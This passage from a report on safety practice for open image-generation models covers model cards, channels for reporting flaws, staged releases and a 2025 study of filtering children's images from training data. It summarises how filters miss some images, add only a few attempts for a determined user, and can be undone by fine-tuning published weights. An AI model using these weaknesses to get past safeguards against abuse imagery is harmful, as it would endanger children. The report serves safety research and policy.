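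Rando and colleagues had suggested a regularly updated public list of individual failures, like the CVE system for software vulnerabilities, which would be more specific than error rates. Neither NVIDIA's card nor Mistral's contains such a list. Mistral mentions only general limitations, such as uneven reliability across languages. Hugging Face gives every model a discussion page, and the checker's had 49 entries by November 2025, but these pages mix confirmed failures with questions and complaints.

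### Contacts and staged releases

CompVis' card for the checker still gives no contact address. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs now publish email addresses for their safety teams, Google's ShieldGemma team gives one in its technical report, and NVIDIA's card links to a page for reporting vulnerabilities. Mistral's card has no contact address or reporting link. Stability AI offers its address for reports of misuse, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a filter may not be sure whether to use it.

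Hugging Face's *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library* (2023) recommend staged releases, with access to some models restricted in particularly sensitive cases. They also commit the library's developers to explaining their choices to users, but the checker's model card did not change.

Companies that release image generators now often ask selected outsiders to test them first. Black Forest Labs had Cinder test early, intermediate and final versions of its FLUX.2 models before each of the five releases. Stability AI tests all its models for the ability to produce child abuse images, and a British law enforcement unit helped test Stable Diffusion 3 before its release. At this stage, a company can still repair or withhold a model. A staged release lets more people look for problems, but the researchers who receive the weights first may leak them. Private testing avoids that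 risk but lets the company decide which results to publish.

### Filtering the training data

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs remove sexual images from their training data, as Rando and colleagues recommended, but recent research suggests that data filtering has limits too.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), a study led by Ana-Maria Cretu, examined a proposal to remove all pictures of children from training data. Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that the researchers evaluated more than 20 automated detection methods. These methods found about 94% of the pictures. At that rate, filtering a collection with 100 million pictures of children would leave about six million of them.

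Cretu and her colleagues then trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered data and measured how many attempts it took to get a picture of a child wearing glasses, a harmless substitute for the prohibited material. Filtering added at most about ten attempts. They also showed that further training can restore a concept even if the original filtering was perfect. They conclude that current methods for filtering out children give limited protection when a company keeps the model's weights private and none when it publishes them.

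The filtering also affected other pictures. When the researchers asked for a "mother", models trained on unfiltered data often added a baby. The filtered models left out the baby, as intended, but also made the women look noticeably older.

The study tested removing images of children, not sexual images, from training data, so it doesn't directly contradict Rando and colleagues. But detectors miss some of these too, and anyone with a model's weights can train it on new sexual images. Filtering the data can make misuse harder, but developers who publish weights can't rely on it alone.

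Cretu also criticises companies that publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well these work. She wants them to test their safeguards against realistic adversaries and publish the results, including any side effects.
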